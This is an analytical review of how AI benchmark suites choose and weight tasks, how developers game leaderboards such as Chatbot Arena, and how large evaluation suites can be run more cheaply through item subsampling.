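Somebody has to choose the tasks in a benchmark, and that choice can affect which method wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) argues that a method succeeds partly because it happens to suit the tasks its field treats as standard. The paper calls this a lottery because a method that suits other, equally reasonable tasks may never attract attention.

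### The same models on different tasks

Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked about 55 models on every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three. Many of the models were variants of one design, so their scores were probably close, and a four-task test is noisier than an eight-task one. SuperGLUE could not reliably pick the best of many similar models, but a much better model might have won on every subset.

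The choice of tasks also changed the winner on Long Range Arena, a suite for models that read long inputs. The overall winner was not the best at any of the five tasks in the analysis. Leaving out a task about tracing paths put the runner-up first. Leaving out ListOps instead, which tests nested operations on lists, put a model first that had not been in the top three.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, did a similar analysis of 4,576 language models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. When they removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fewer than 3% of pairs of models changed order, yet the leader fell to fourth. They also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. First place changed in 38% of them, and 23 models came first at least once. Even when the weights stayed close to equal, first place changed in 12% of sets. The leader under equal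 weights was only 441st in mathematics.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than their weights do. For subsets of four benchmarks, agreement with the full ranking (τ) ranged from 0.764 to 0.943. Leaving a benchmark out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so choosing and weighting benchmarks differ only in degree.

Other rankings have moved less. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mix of subjects in a test. A model's accuracy typically varied by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and some pairs of models swapped places, but the overall order largely held. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks models that use software tools for financial work. Its top three and top five stayed the same when more weight went to metrics calculated by a program and less to those scored by a language model. But these metrics all cover the same kind of work,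 so the result is little evidence about benchmarks that combine different kinds, such as mathematics and translation.

On this evidence, task choice often decides which of several close rivals comes first, but it seldom makes a weak model look strong.

### Near-copies of a task

Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on each of five coding tasks, and B leads A by 5 points on each of five mathematics tasks, so their average scores are tied. If someone adds five near-copies of the coding tasks and A leads by 5 points on those too, A moves ahead by (50 − 25)/15, or 1.7 points on average. The new tasks have taught us nothing new about either model. A is ahead because coding now makes up two thirds of the score instead of half.

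Real suites overlap in this way. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard had a rank correlation of 0.96. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions, has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found they formed only seven groups. One group consisted of simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript.

Sha and Zhao measure the overlap in a suite with a figure called effective dimensionality:

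ED = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here each p is the share of the variation that one principal component accounts for. The result would be 6 for six unrelated benchmarks with equal variation, and 1 for six that ranked and spaced the models identically. It is 1.7 for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Removing MMLU-Pro changes this by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changes it by 0.30. Sha and Zhao recommend the figure as a quick check for redundancy, not as a count of abilities.

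It can be hard to tell which tasks are copies. One image suite that Dehghani and colleagues studied includes two tasks, counting objects and judging distance, that use the same pictures. Yet results on the distance task correlated negatively with the overall score, so it was not redundant. Comparing results instead of content can also mislead. Desai and colleagues found that, as with answer formats, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the grader predicted their agreement better than a shared purpose did. A designer who looked only at scores might therefore merge tests of different abilities because they share a type of grader.

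### Weights that discount copies

The simplest correction is to sort the tasks into groups and give each group equal weight. If coding and mathematics each count for 50%, A and B tie again however many coding tasks there are. But similarity is a matter of degree, so the designer would need an arbitrary cut-off for grouping tasks together. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes weights that change gradually with similarity.

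The designer chooses a measure of similarity and places each task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, then draws a ball of the same radius around every point. Any volume inside just one ball is credited to that ball's task, and any volume where balls overlap is split equally among their tasks. A task's weight is its share of the total volume the balls cover.

On a line, each ball is just a stretch. Suppose a coding task is at 0, a near-copy at 0.2 and a mathematics task at 10, and the radius is 1. The two coding stretches overlap for a length of 1.8, so each task gets half of that, plus the 0.2 that it covers alone. The mathematics task has its whole stretch of 2 to itself:

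| Task | Votes | Weight | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | 1.1 | 26% | 33% |
| Near-copy | 1.1 | 26% | 33% |
| Mathematics task | 2.0 | 48% | 33% |

Coding as a whole gets 52% instead of 67%. If the copy were exact, it would get 50%.

Adding a copy of a task can still take weight from other tasks close to the original, but takes hardly any from distant ones. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a rule that also stopped copies from taking weight from close tasks would sometimes have to give one task twice the weight of another that is almost identical to it.

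They prove that their rule has the properties they want when similarity is ordinary straight-line distance. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) give a version for any measure of distance and prove a limit on how much total weight anyone can gain by adding near-copies, however many they add. Their main example is coordinated posting on social media. Because the measure of distance decides which posts count as copies, they say people should choose it openly and agree on it. The same applies to benchmarks, where the measure decides which tasks count as copies.

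### Keeping every score

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested similar weights on real results. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about a tenth of all the possible combinations. They wanted to keep all the usable scores without letting subjects with many benchmarks dominate. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, so that easy and hard tests share one scale.
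2. Use a language model to turn each benchmark's written description into a point, then calculate how crowded its surroundings are. The benchmark itself counts as 1, and every other benchmark adds e^(−d²/2h²), where d is its distance and h sets how quickly the effect fades.
3. Give each benchmark a weight of 1 divided by its crowding, and estimate each model's ability from its weighted results.

An exact copy has a distance of 0 and adds 1 to the crowding. An original with four copies and no other neighbours therefore has a crowding of 5, and each of the five entries gets a fifth of a normal weight.

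Lin and Lin first checked whether the extra scores were useful. They predicted rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit, using either ten well-known benchmarks or the full collection. The average rank correlation was 0.804 with the ten benchmarks and 0.839 with the full collection. Equal weights gave nearly the same increase, from 0.804 to 0.840, so the improvement came from the additional scores rather than the weights.

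The weights did make the ranking more stable. Lin and Lin took eight benchmarks in turn, added four exact copies of each, and measured how many places the models moved on average:

| Share of the original's models that also had results on the copies | Equal weights | Crowding weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The advantage reversed at 25% because the copies reduce the original's weight for every model. If a model has results only on the original, that test counts for a fifth of its intended weight, and the model has no results on the copies to supply the rest. Lin and Lin corrected this by calculating crowding separately for each model, counting only the benchmarks on which it has results. This reduced average movement at 25% to 0.15 places. They also tried a rule from Berriaud and colleagues, which did best when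 every model had results on the copies.

The collection also allowed a harder, more natural test than exact copies, because an outside organisation had re-measured results on thirteen of the benchmarks. Including both sets of results raised those benchmarks' share of a model's weight from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weights, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% under the corrected method. The corrected weights therefore help protect against a padded suite, although they did not make predictions more accurate.

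### Choosing a representative subset

Another approach is to leave out similar tasks, which also saves money. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) compared several ways to do this. In the farthest-first method, the designer describes each dataset by features that do not depend on the models' results, and starts with the dataset farthest from the average. The designer then keeps adding the dataset that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. Near-copies of chosen datasets are therefore among the last to be added.

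Researchers tested each method of selecting datasets in 200 trials. In each trial, the method chose a subset from a random 80% of the available datasets, and they compared the subset's ranking with the ranking from all the datasets. With 112 datasets of measurements over time, such as sensor readings, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.95 using five datasets. With 57 language tasks from MTEB, a typical method needed five or six tasks to reach 0.90 on average, but about 12 to reach it reliably. With 30 datasets for recommender systems, no method preserved the order better than choosing at random.

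A subset of tasks can also roughly preserve the overall ranking of models but put the wrong one first. On the language tasks, farthest-first selection beat random selection on rank correlation but did worse on mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the best model is ranked near the top. Averaged over subset sizes, its mean reciprocal rank was about 0.44 with one measure of distance, compared with 0.64 for random selection.

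Gusev and Zaytsev treat the full suite's ranking as correct, so their methods cannot remove a bias in the suite. In the earlier example, the suite with ten coding tasks and five mathematics tasks ranks A first. A subset with one coding task and one mathematics task would show a tie, which would count as an error under their test.

### Weights as incentives

Weights also influence what developers work on next. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) study this in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* with a principal-agent model, which economists use to work out how an employer should reward a worker. The employer here is the benchmark's designer, who announces how much each test item will count. The worker is an AI developer, who then spends money on whatever raises the total score most cheaply. The designer anticipates this response when choosing the weights.

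For a single item, let v be its weight, w the value to society of each point of improvement, x how easily developers can improve it, s the variance of the noise in its score, and r how much developers dislike risk. A developer facing weight v improves the item by xv at a cost of xv²/2. The noise imposes a further cost of rsv²/2, because the effort may not show up in the score. The designer wants the largest value of

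wxv − xv²/2 − rsv²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = w · x / (x + rs)

Suppose two items are equally valuable to society, with w = 1 and rs = 1 for both. If x is 4 for the first item and 0.25 for the second, their weights should be 0.8 and 0.2. Without noise, both weights would be 1, so in this model an item that is hard to improve should count for less only because its score is noisy. A more precise test would justify giving that item more weight.

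Haupt and colleagues estimated value, ease of improvement and noise separately for questions from MMLU, HellaSwag and several other common tests, but they did not calculate a full set of weights for a real benchmark. To estimate value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers where they wanted AI to automate or assist their work, and had a language model judge which work activities each question draws on. By the automation measure, only 6% of the weighted links between questions and work activities involved activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance. Between 27% and 29% involved activities where workers wanted little or no AI.

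Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions, while more pretraining was the cheapest for 14%. Improving performance on a typical question in the second group cost 29 times as much as in the first. Weighting all questions equally therefore encourages developers to work on the ones that fine-tuning can improve.

These estimates come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the costs may be very different for today's leading models. The survey is also a narrow measure of value. In one comparison of 317 questions, every mathematics question ranked below at least one general-knowledge question on both automation and assistance, but scientists might value the mathematics questions highly. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out consumers, students, scientific users and effects on safety.

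### Tasks that nobody included

Reweighting cannot make up for a task that is missing from the suite. Dehghani and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to reviewers asking for results on familiar benchmarks and authors learning to provide them. They checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed ways to improve pretrained language models, and found that all of them used GLUE. Seven of GLUE's tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which favours models that can process both together. Dehghani and colleagues suspect that other plausible tasks would have encouraged different designs.

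The choice of languages is a similar decision. A model could become much better at Korean without improving its GLUE score. Benchmarks can also cover some occupations poorly. The questions that Haupt and colleagues studied mostly involve finding and analysing information and making decisions, and their list of activities included only cognitive work. Benchmarks can omit harms too. Rankings such as HELM Lite's cover only capability, so giving dangerous advice does not lower a model's rank.

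Defenders of combined scores can answer that anyone can challenge published weights, such as those of Artificial Analysis. The critics relied on similar openness, because Dehghani and colleagues and Sha and Zhao needed separate results for each task to test other subsets and weights. When a buyer weighs up fifty results privately, nobody else can challenge the weights.

There is a good case for publishing weights, but the stated weights may not show how much each ability counts. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard each make up a sixth of the Open LLM Leaderboard score, so a third of the score comes from two tests that rank models almost identically. Wrong answers in a test's scoring key can also reduce its influence without changing its stated weight, as Zhang and Hardt's noise experiment showed. Weights calculated from the positions of written descriptions are harder to dispute than a stated weight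 of 25% for coding. Someone who objects that a language is missing also has to find people to write the tasks.

### Evidence that task choice matters less

To test directly how much task choice affects the winner, several independent teams could build suites for the same purpose, such as choosing a model for office work. Each team would fix its tasks and weights before seeing any results, then run its suite on the same leading models, all released within a few months of each other. If one model came first in nearly every suite, by more than the noise in the scores, task choice would matter much less than Dehghani and colleagues claim. If the winners differed but did equally well in real offices, task choice would still matter to companies that advertise a first place, but hardly at all to their customers.

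Researchers could first run an easier check on existing data by keeping the tasks and weights fixed and repeatedly resampling the questions within each task. If first place changed about as often as it does with different tasks or weights, the leading models would be too close for the benchmark to separate, and it would need more questions before researchers debated which tasks to include.

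## What competition for leaderboard places does to the results

Once a leaderboard's tasks and weights are public, developers know what will raise their rank. Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A high score usually reflects ability if nobody is trying to win the test, but when first place attracts customers and investors, developers look for the easiest way to gain points, which may not be to build a better model. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard", where hill-climbing means making whatever changes raise a score.

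### Five ways to gain points

Developers can raise a score without making a model more useful in at least five ways:

| Method | Example | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Training on the test questions and answers | Ask new questions of the same kind |
| Training on the test task | Practising lettered multiple-choice questions | Ask the same questions in another format |
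| Testing many variants | Trying 27 versions and publishing the best score | Retest the published version with new questions or voters |
| Selective reporting | Running 20 benchmarks and announcing eight | Run all 20 |
| Favourable settings | Using the prompt that gives the highest score | Test every model with the same prompts |

Contamination can be accidental, because test questions circulate on the web. The other four often break no rule, and developers may have honest reasons for them. For example, a company has to choose between versions of its model somehow.

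Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is true. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer's model will be ahead on about ten benchmarks, by an average of 4 points, and the developer can report only those. V4 Pro looked much closer to the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's, although DeepSeek may have had other reasons for choosing them.

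The effect of test settings varies widely. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites one study in which reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard, and another in which formatting changed accuracy by 76 points. In Messing's own test on MMLU, four prompt wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Even that small range could change the order of two closely ranked models.

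When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader can matter much more than the wording of the prompt. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing found that the grader accounted for 44% of the variation in ratings and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Averaging over the main sources of variation, for example by using several graders, reduced the room for gaming by roughly 43%.

### The best of ten equal models

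Testing many variants can raise a published score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors are independent. The average error is zero, but the developer publishes only the highest rating:

| Variants tested | Average error of the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
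| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

The best score among several variants tends to overstate the winner's true quality, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If the variants really do differ, part of the gain is genuine. When noise and true quality each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average, and about half of that will be real.

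The gain from luck is smaller when variants answer the same questions, because a lucky set of questions helps them all. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 12 families of related models and found a correlation of at least 0.56 between the random errors of any two models in the same family. At that correlation, the best of ten would score about 10 points too high instead of 15. This protection is weaker on a site where people vote, since each variant faces different voters and prompts.

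### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns visitors' votes into a rating for each model, on a scale like the one used for chess players. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of the site's contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

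"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that developers could test several unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena under false names, see the results, and withdraw any they did not want to publish. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 such variants from Meta, tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

To see how much a developer could gain from multiple entries, Singh and colleagues entered the same small Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

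Frequent testing also gives developers more data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it, so it collects more if it enters more variants or Arena shows its models more often. Single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the startup Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

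This data is useful partly because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model three times with different shares of Arena data. They then compared it with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, using a language model as the judge:

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
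|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The model learned from the training to give answers that suit Arena's prompts, or at least the judge, but it did not get better at answering exam questions.

### The operators' reply

LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. The passage Willison (2024) quoted that April allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models but did not specify how many. LMArena adds that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, more than it had helped xAI or OpenAI test. It explains that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

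LMArena also disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing, but put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That would imply a random error of about 5 points per rating, half of what the table above assumes. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, four other models fell within a gap of 17 points, so even 11 points could move a model up two or three places.

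LMArena also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism. Only chance could have separated two copies of the same model, and a developer who tests many variants and publishes the best is taking advantage of such chance differences.

The reply is stronger on data access. ArenaHard has no human voters, so the doubled win rate does not show that a model would rise as far on Arena itself. The operators also told The Decoder that it is "a positive thing" if early testing helps models suit millions of users. That is reasonable if voters prefer better answers, but less so if they prefer flattery or attractive formatting.

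LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Visitors to the leaderboard could easily have assumed that the score was for the model Meta had released for download.

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted one of them, judging by its current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

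| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive results for unreleased models privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models most often where ratings are least certain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
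| List all retired models | A public list |

Arena has dealt with luck in another way. If people voted on a model before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. How well this works depends on whether the old votes still count. A rating that was 15 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be 9 points too high after 2,000 more if all 5,000 counted equally. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that developers would gain nothing from luck in private testing if the ranking used only the new votes.

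The policy also requires developers who list a model early to confirm in writing that they will release the same one, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. But Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve, so companies that test more continue to get more data.

A developer can also exploit luck openly, by releasing several near-copies of a model and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues simulated this with Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026, and some models rose seven or more places with a single copy. Adding copies of other models can also raise a model's rank, because it changes the competition. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of whichever other model helped most raised a contender by up to 15 places, though usually by one to seven.

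Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before the votes come in. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1,190 and the second 1,210, the rule lowers the second score to 1,190. The company's best score is therefore always the first copy's, so the second brings no advantage. Developers may not know which of their models is better, so one version of the rule ignores their ranking when the votes clearly separate the models.

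Arena now earns money from companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's annualised revenue from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses had reached $100 million by June. This gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, although a ranking that nobody trusted would be worth little to them.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

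Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. The company tested downloadable models itself, on the same benchmarks and with standard settings. This prevented developers from using two of the five methods, leaving out bad results and picking a favourable prompt.

The leaderboard included more than 11,000 models over its lifetime, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. By 2024 the original benchmarks had become too easy, and in June a second version replaced them with six harder ones: IFEval, MuSR, GPQA, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. This version eventually ranked 4,576 models.

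With so many entries, most differences in rank meant very little. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the first version. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance, even without any hidden testing.

The model in first place had a clear lead by the usual standard. Yang and Chen found that its developer could have tested eight hidden variants before that lead stopped being convincing, assuming the variants' errors had a correlation of 0.56 and using their strictest correction for uncertainty. Nobody outside the company knows how many variants it tested, and Yang and Chen do not accuse it of wrongdoing.

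Scoring errors also affected models' rankings. Hugging Face rescored 3,751 entries in February 2025 because its software had rejected some correct mathematics answers over their formatting. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

The leaderboard closed the next month. In a post on the site on 14 March, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended leaderboards run by others, including Chatbot Arena. In the same post, burtenshaw welcomed the change, saying that the community can share the work instead of relying on one company to test every model. The post does not mention gaming. One user replied angrily that the remaining leaderboards covered mainly the big companies' models, and that independent developers had lost the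 place to compare their own.

### Community Evals

Hugging Face returned to the problem on 4 February 2026 with a decentralised system, described in its *Community Evals* (2026). A benchmark's dataset page can now host its own leaderboard. The benchmark's creators publish a file that specifies how to run the test, and the site collects scores from the pages of individual models. Anybody can submit a score for any model, with a link to the evidence, and a badge marks results that others can reproduce. The first benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

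The system makes favourable settings easier to spot, because each benchmark has a public specification and the site records every change to a score. It does less to prevent selective reporting, because a model's authors can hide results that others submit. A missing score may mean that nobody ran the test or that the authors disliked the outcome. Hugging Face says that the system "makes the game visible", but concedes that it will not stop developers from training on test sets.

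Spreading results over many leaderboards probably does more to create new chances to win than to reduce developers' desire to win. Arena alone has separate rankings for text, search, documents, web development, agents, and several kinds of image and video, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A developer who cannot lead one ranking can look for another to lead. First place on a small leaderboard is worth less, but it may also take less effort to get, and fewer people will check it. Still, decentralisation prevents any one company's mistake or favouritism from distorting every ranking at once.

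### What competition has achieved

Defenders of leaderboards can point to ImageNet, where people competing for places produced methods that also worked elsewhere. Recht and colleagues found that, after almost ten years of competition on the same test images, the ranking of models held up on new ones, so reusing the images had done less damage than many people feared. Salaudeen and Hardt found that the ranking held up even with entirely different classes.

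Competition for leaderboard places can produce real progress even if some individual scores are too high. One explanation is that researchers try methods on their own data and abandon those that raise the score on only one test. They copy the useful methods, and later models build on them.

This defence is weaker for today's leading language models. ImageNet's competitors mostly published their methods, so others could try them. Companies now keep much of their training data and many of their methods secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a gain came from a trick. Customers can still notice when a model disappoints them, but only after they start using it.

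The scoring rule may also affect what developers build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites a theoretical result that ranking by the ordinary win rate can push developers towards similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise.

### Whether many tasks are harder to game

A suite of many tasks gives some protection against gaming, but how much depends on the method. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that halving the winner's expected advantage from luck takes about four times as many tasks. A task with few questions can also cause most of the random variation in the average. When Yang and Chen weighted GSM8K and MMLU equally for one family of models, GSM8K had 9% of the questions but caused 91% of the variation.

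Contamination becomes harder when a developer has to memorise more tests, and calculations by Gordienko and colleagues suggest that ranking by mean win rate makes it harder still.

Training for one kind of test also has less effect on a varied suite. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the win rate on ArenaHard rose by 26 points. That gain would raise the average of 20 equally weighted tests by only 1.3 points if the other scores stayed the same. But all 57 subjects in MMLU use lettered options, so practice with that format can help on all of them.

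More tasks make selective reporting easier, unless somebody publishes all the scores. Reiter (2025) says that complex tests such as Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench are more meaningful than multiple-choice questions but probably easier to game. If so, replacing simple tasks with realistic ones could make a suite more useful but also easier to game.

Direct evidence from real developers is scarce. Ho and colleagues checked for gaming in the Epoch index, but their check covered too few benchmarks to be conclusive. The calculations and small experiments suggest that a suite is harder to game when its tasks come from different sources, use different formats, and all count towards a published result, and that the number of tasks matters less.

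### Sealed and proctored tests

Some of these problems would disappear if developers never saw the questions. In a sealed test, the organisers keep both the questions and the answers secret. In a proctored test, an independent organisation also runs all the models under the same conditions.

Keeping a test secret is difficult when the model is closed. Such models usually run on the developer's own computers, so the organisers have to send the questions there, just as Arena sends its visitors' prompts. After the first run, secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to keep the questions. The organisers could ask to run the model on computers outside the developer's control, but the developer would then have to trust them with the model, its most valuable property. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, a serious drawback given that even a well-regarded benchmark such as FrontierMath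 turned out to have many.

Secret questions do not prevent selection either, if developers can enter many variants and see the scores. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask how many candidates a developer tested and how it fixed the list before seeing any results. They admit that a declared number proves little by itself, and mention confirming the result on separate data as another option. A leaderboard could let developers practise on public questions as often as they liked, then accept one entry from each for a single run on new, secret questions. A company could test fifty variants beforehand without benefiting from lucky scores, because it would not have chosen its entry using the questions that decided its rank.

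## Whether thousands of tasks can be kept correct and affordable

A large and varied suite is harder to game, but running it costs money and someone has to make sure its answer keys are right. Supporters of large suites hope to keep costs down by testing each model on a small sample of the tasks, and to catch errors by having AI check them. Others would rather have a few hundred tasks that experts have checked.

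### What a run costs

Zhang reports in *Why LLM Benchmarking is Broken and How to Fix It* that evaluating one model, the 176-billion-parameter Bloom, on HELM's scenarios and metrics took 4,200 GPU hours, equivalent to running one GPU for 175 days. Von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) list such computing demands and limited access to the hardware among the main barriers to benchmarking in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*.

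Tests of AI agents are expensive for a different reason. A model can answer an MMLU question in one step, but an agent fixing a software bug has to read files, run programs and try again when something fails. Each agent task has its own instructions, working environment and scoring program, but usually counts as a single test item.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives prices from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents under standard conditions:

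| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one run | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (shortened version) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA, general assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web, using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| TAU-bench Airline, customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |

The average cost of a SWE-bench task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. Both models date from 2025, so current prices may be quite different. The leaderboard's first round, on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000 with one run for each combination of model and scaffold. Five runs of each, to measure how much the scores vary by chance, would have cost about $200,000.

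### Estimating a full score from a few items

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and past results show that they fall into groups of 60, 30 and 10. Within each group, models that got one question right nearly always got the others right. A tester can then ask one question, called an anchor item, from each group and weight each answer by the size of its group. A new model that gets only the first and third anchors right has an estimated score of 60 + 10, or 70%.

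The 2024 paper *tinyBenchmarks* describes methods of this kind with an estimation error under 2%. It also warns that the groups can be misleading when the new model specialises in one subject. A medical model might get the first anchor wrong but correctly answer half of the 60 questions that anchor represents.

Item response theory offers another way to choose. It applies the same kind of capability-and-difficulty curve as the Epoch index to single items. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, the information from that item is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. An item that nearly every model solves or fails therefore adds little. *Enough is Enough* explains that each extra item also adds less new information because items share subjects and formats.

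Ndzomga turned this into a simple rule for testing agents: run only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the six with known prices, it would save about $450 of the roughly $720 it costs to test a typical agent.

The shortened benchmarks ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 when agents were added in order of release and 0.93 when the new agent used an unfamiliar scaffold. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the selected tasks. But the choice of tasks clearly mattered. Selecting the hardest tasks gave an average correlation of only 0.64 across the benchmarks and tests, because most agents fail all of them. One random selection on Online Mind2Web gave 0.54.

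Scores were harder to predict than rankings. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in scores when one agent was left out, but only 65% when a whole scaffold was left out. Ndzomga therefore recommends publishing rankings from the short version instead of scores. Even in the least favourable test, the best methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The other 10% probably include many of the close rivals a buyer is choosing between.

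The rule also needs earlier results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four such tasks out of 65. A big improvement in models can make the selection useless. If two new agents solve every medium task, they tie on the short version, even if one also solves most of the hard tasks the rule left out. Ndzomga advises running the full benchmark again after such an improvement.

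### Why the estimates fail for better models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 estimation methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. The methods could see full results for some models but only 50 items for the models whose scores they had to estimate. In one experiment, the two groups were random selections from the same list. In the other, the methods learned from the worst half of the models and estimated the scores of the best 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

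| Method, using 50 items | Similar models | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory combined with anchor items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction corrected with a random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that was most accurate for similar models was among the least accurate for better ones, and using more items hardly helped. With 200 items, its error on better models was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for a plain random sample. The method based on item response theory lost its advantage but was not meaningfully worse than the random sample.

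A regression gives weight to the questions that separated the older models, and those weights can be useless for a better one. Suppose every older model failed the same 30 questions on a 100-question test. Those questions did not separate the older models, so they get no weight. If a new model solves 20 of them, its estimated score does not rise even when some of the 20 are in the sample, whereas a plain average would include the sampled successes. Zhang and colleagues also found that errors tended to grow as a model's pattern of right and wrong answers became less like the older models' patterns.

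The last method in the table partly avoids the problem. It predicts the new model's result on every item, compares the predictions with the actual results on the random sample, and corrects the total for the average mistake. It beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for better models, but the average improvement was only about 13%.

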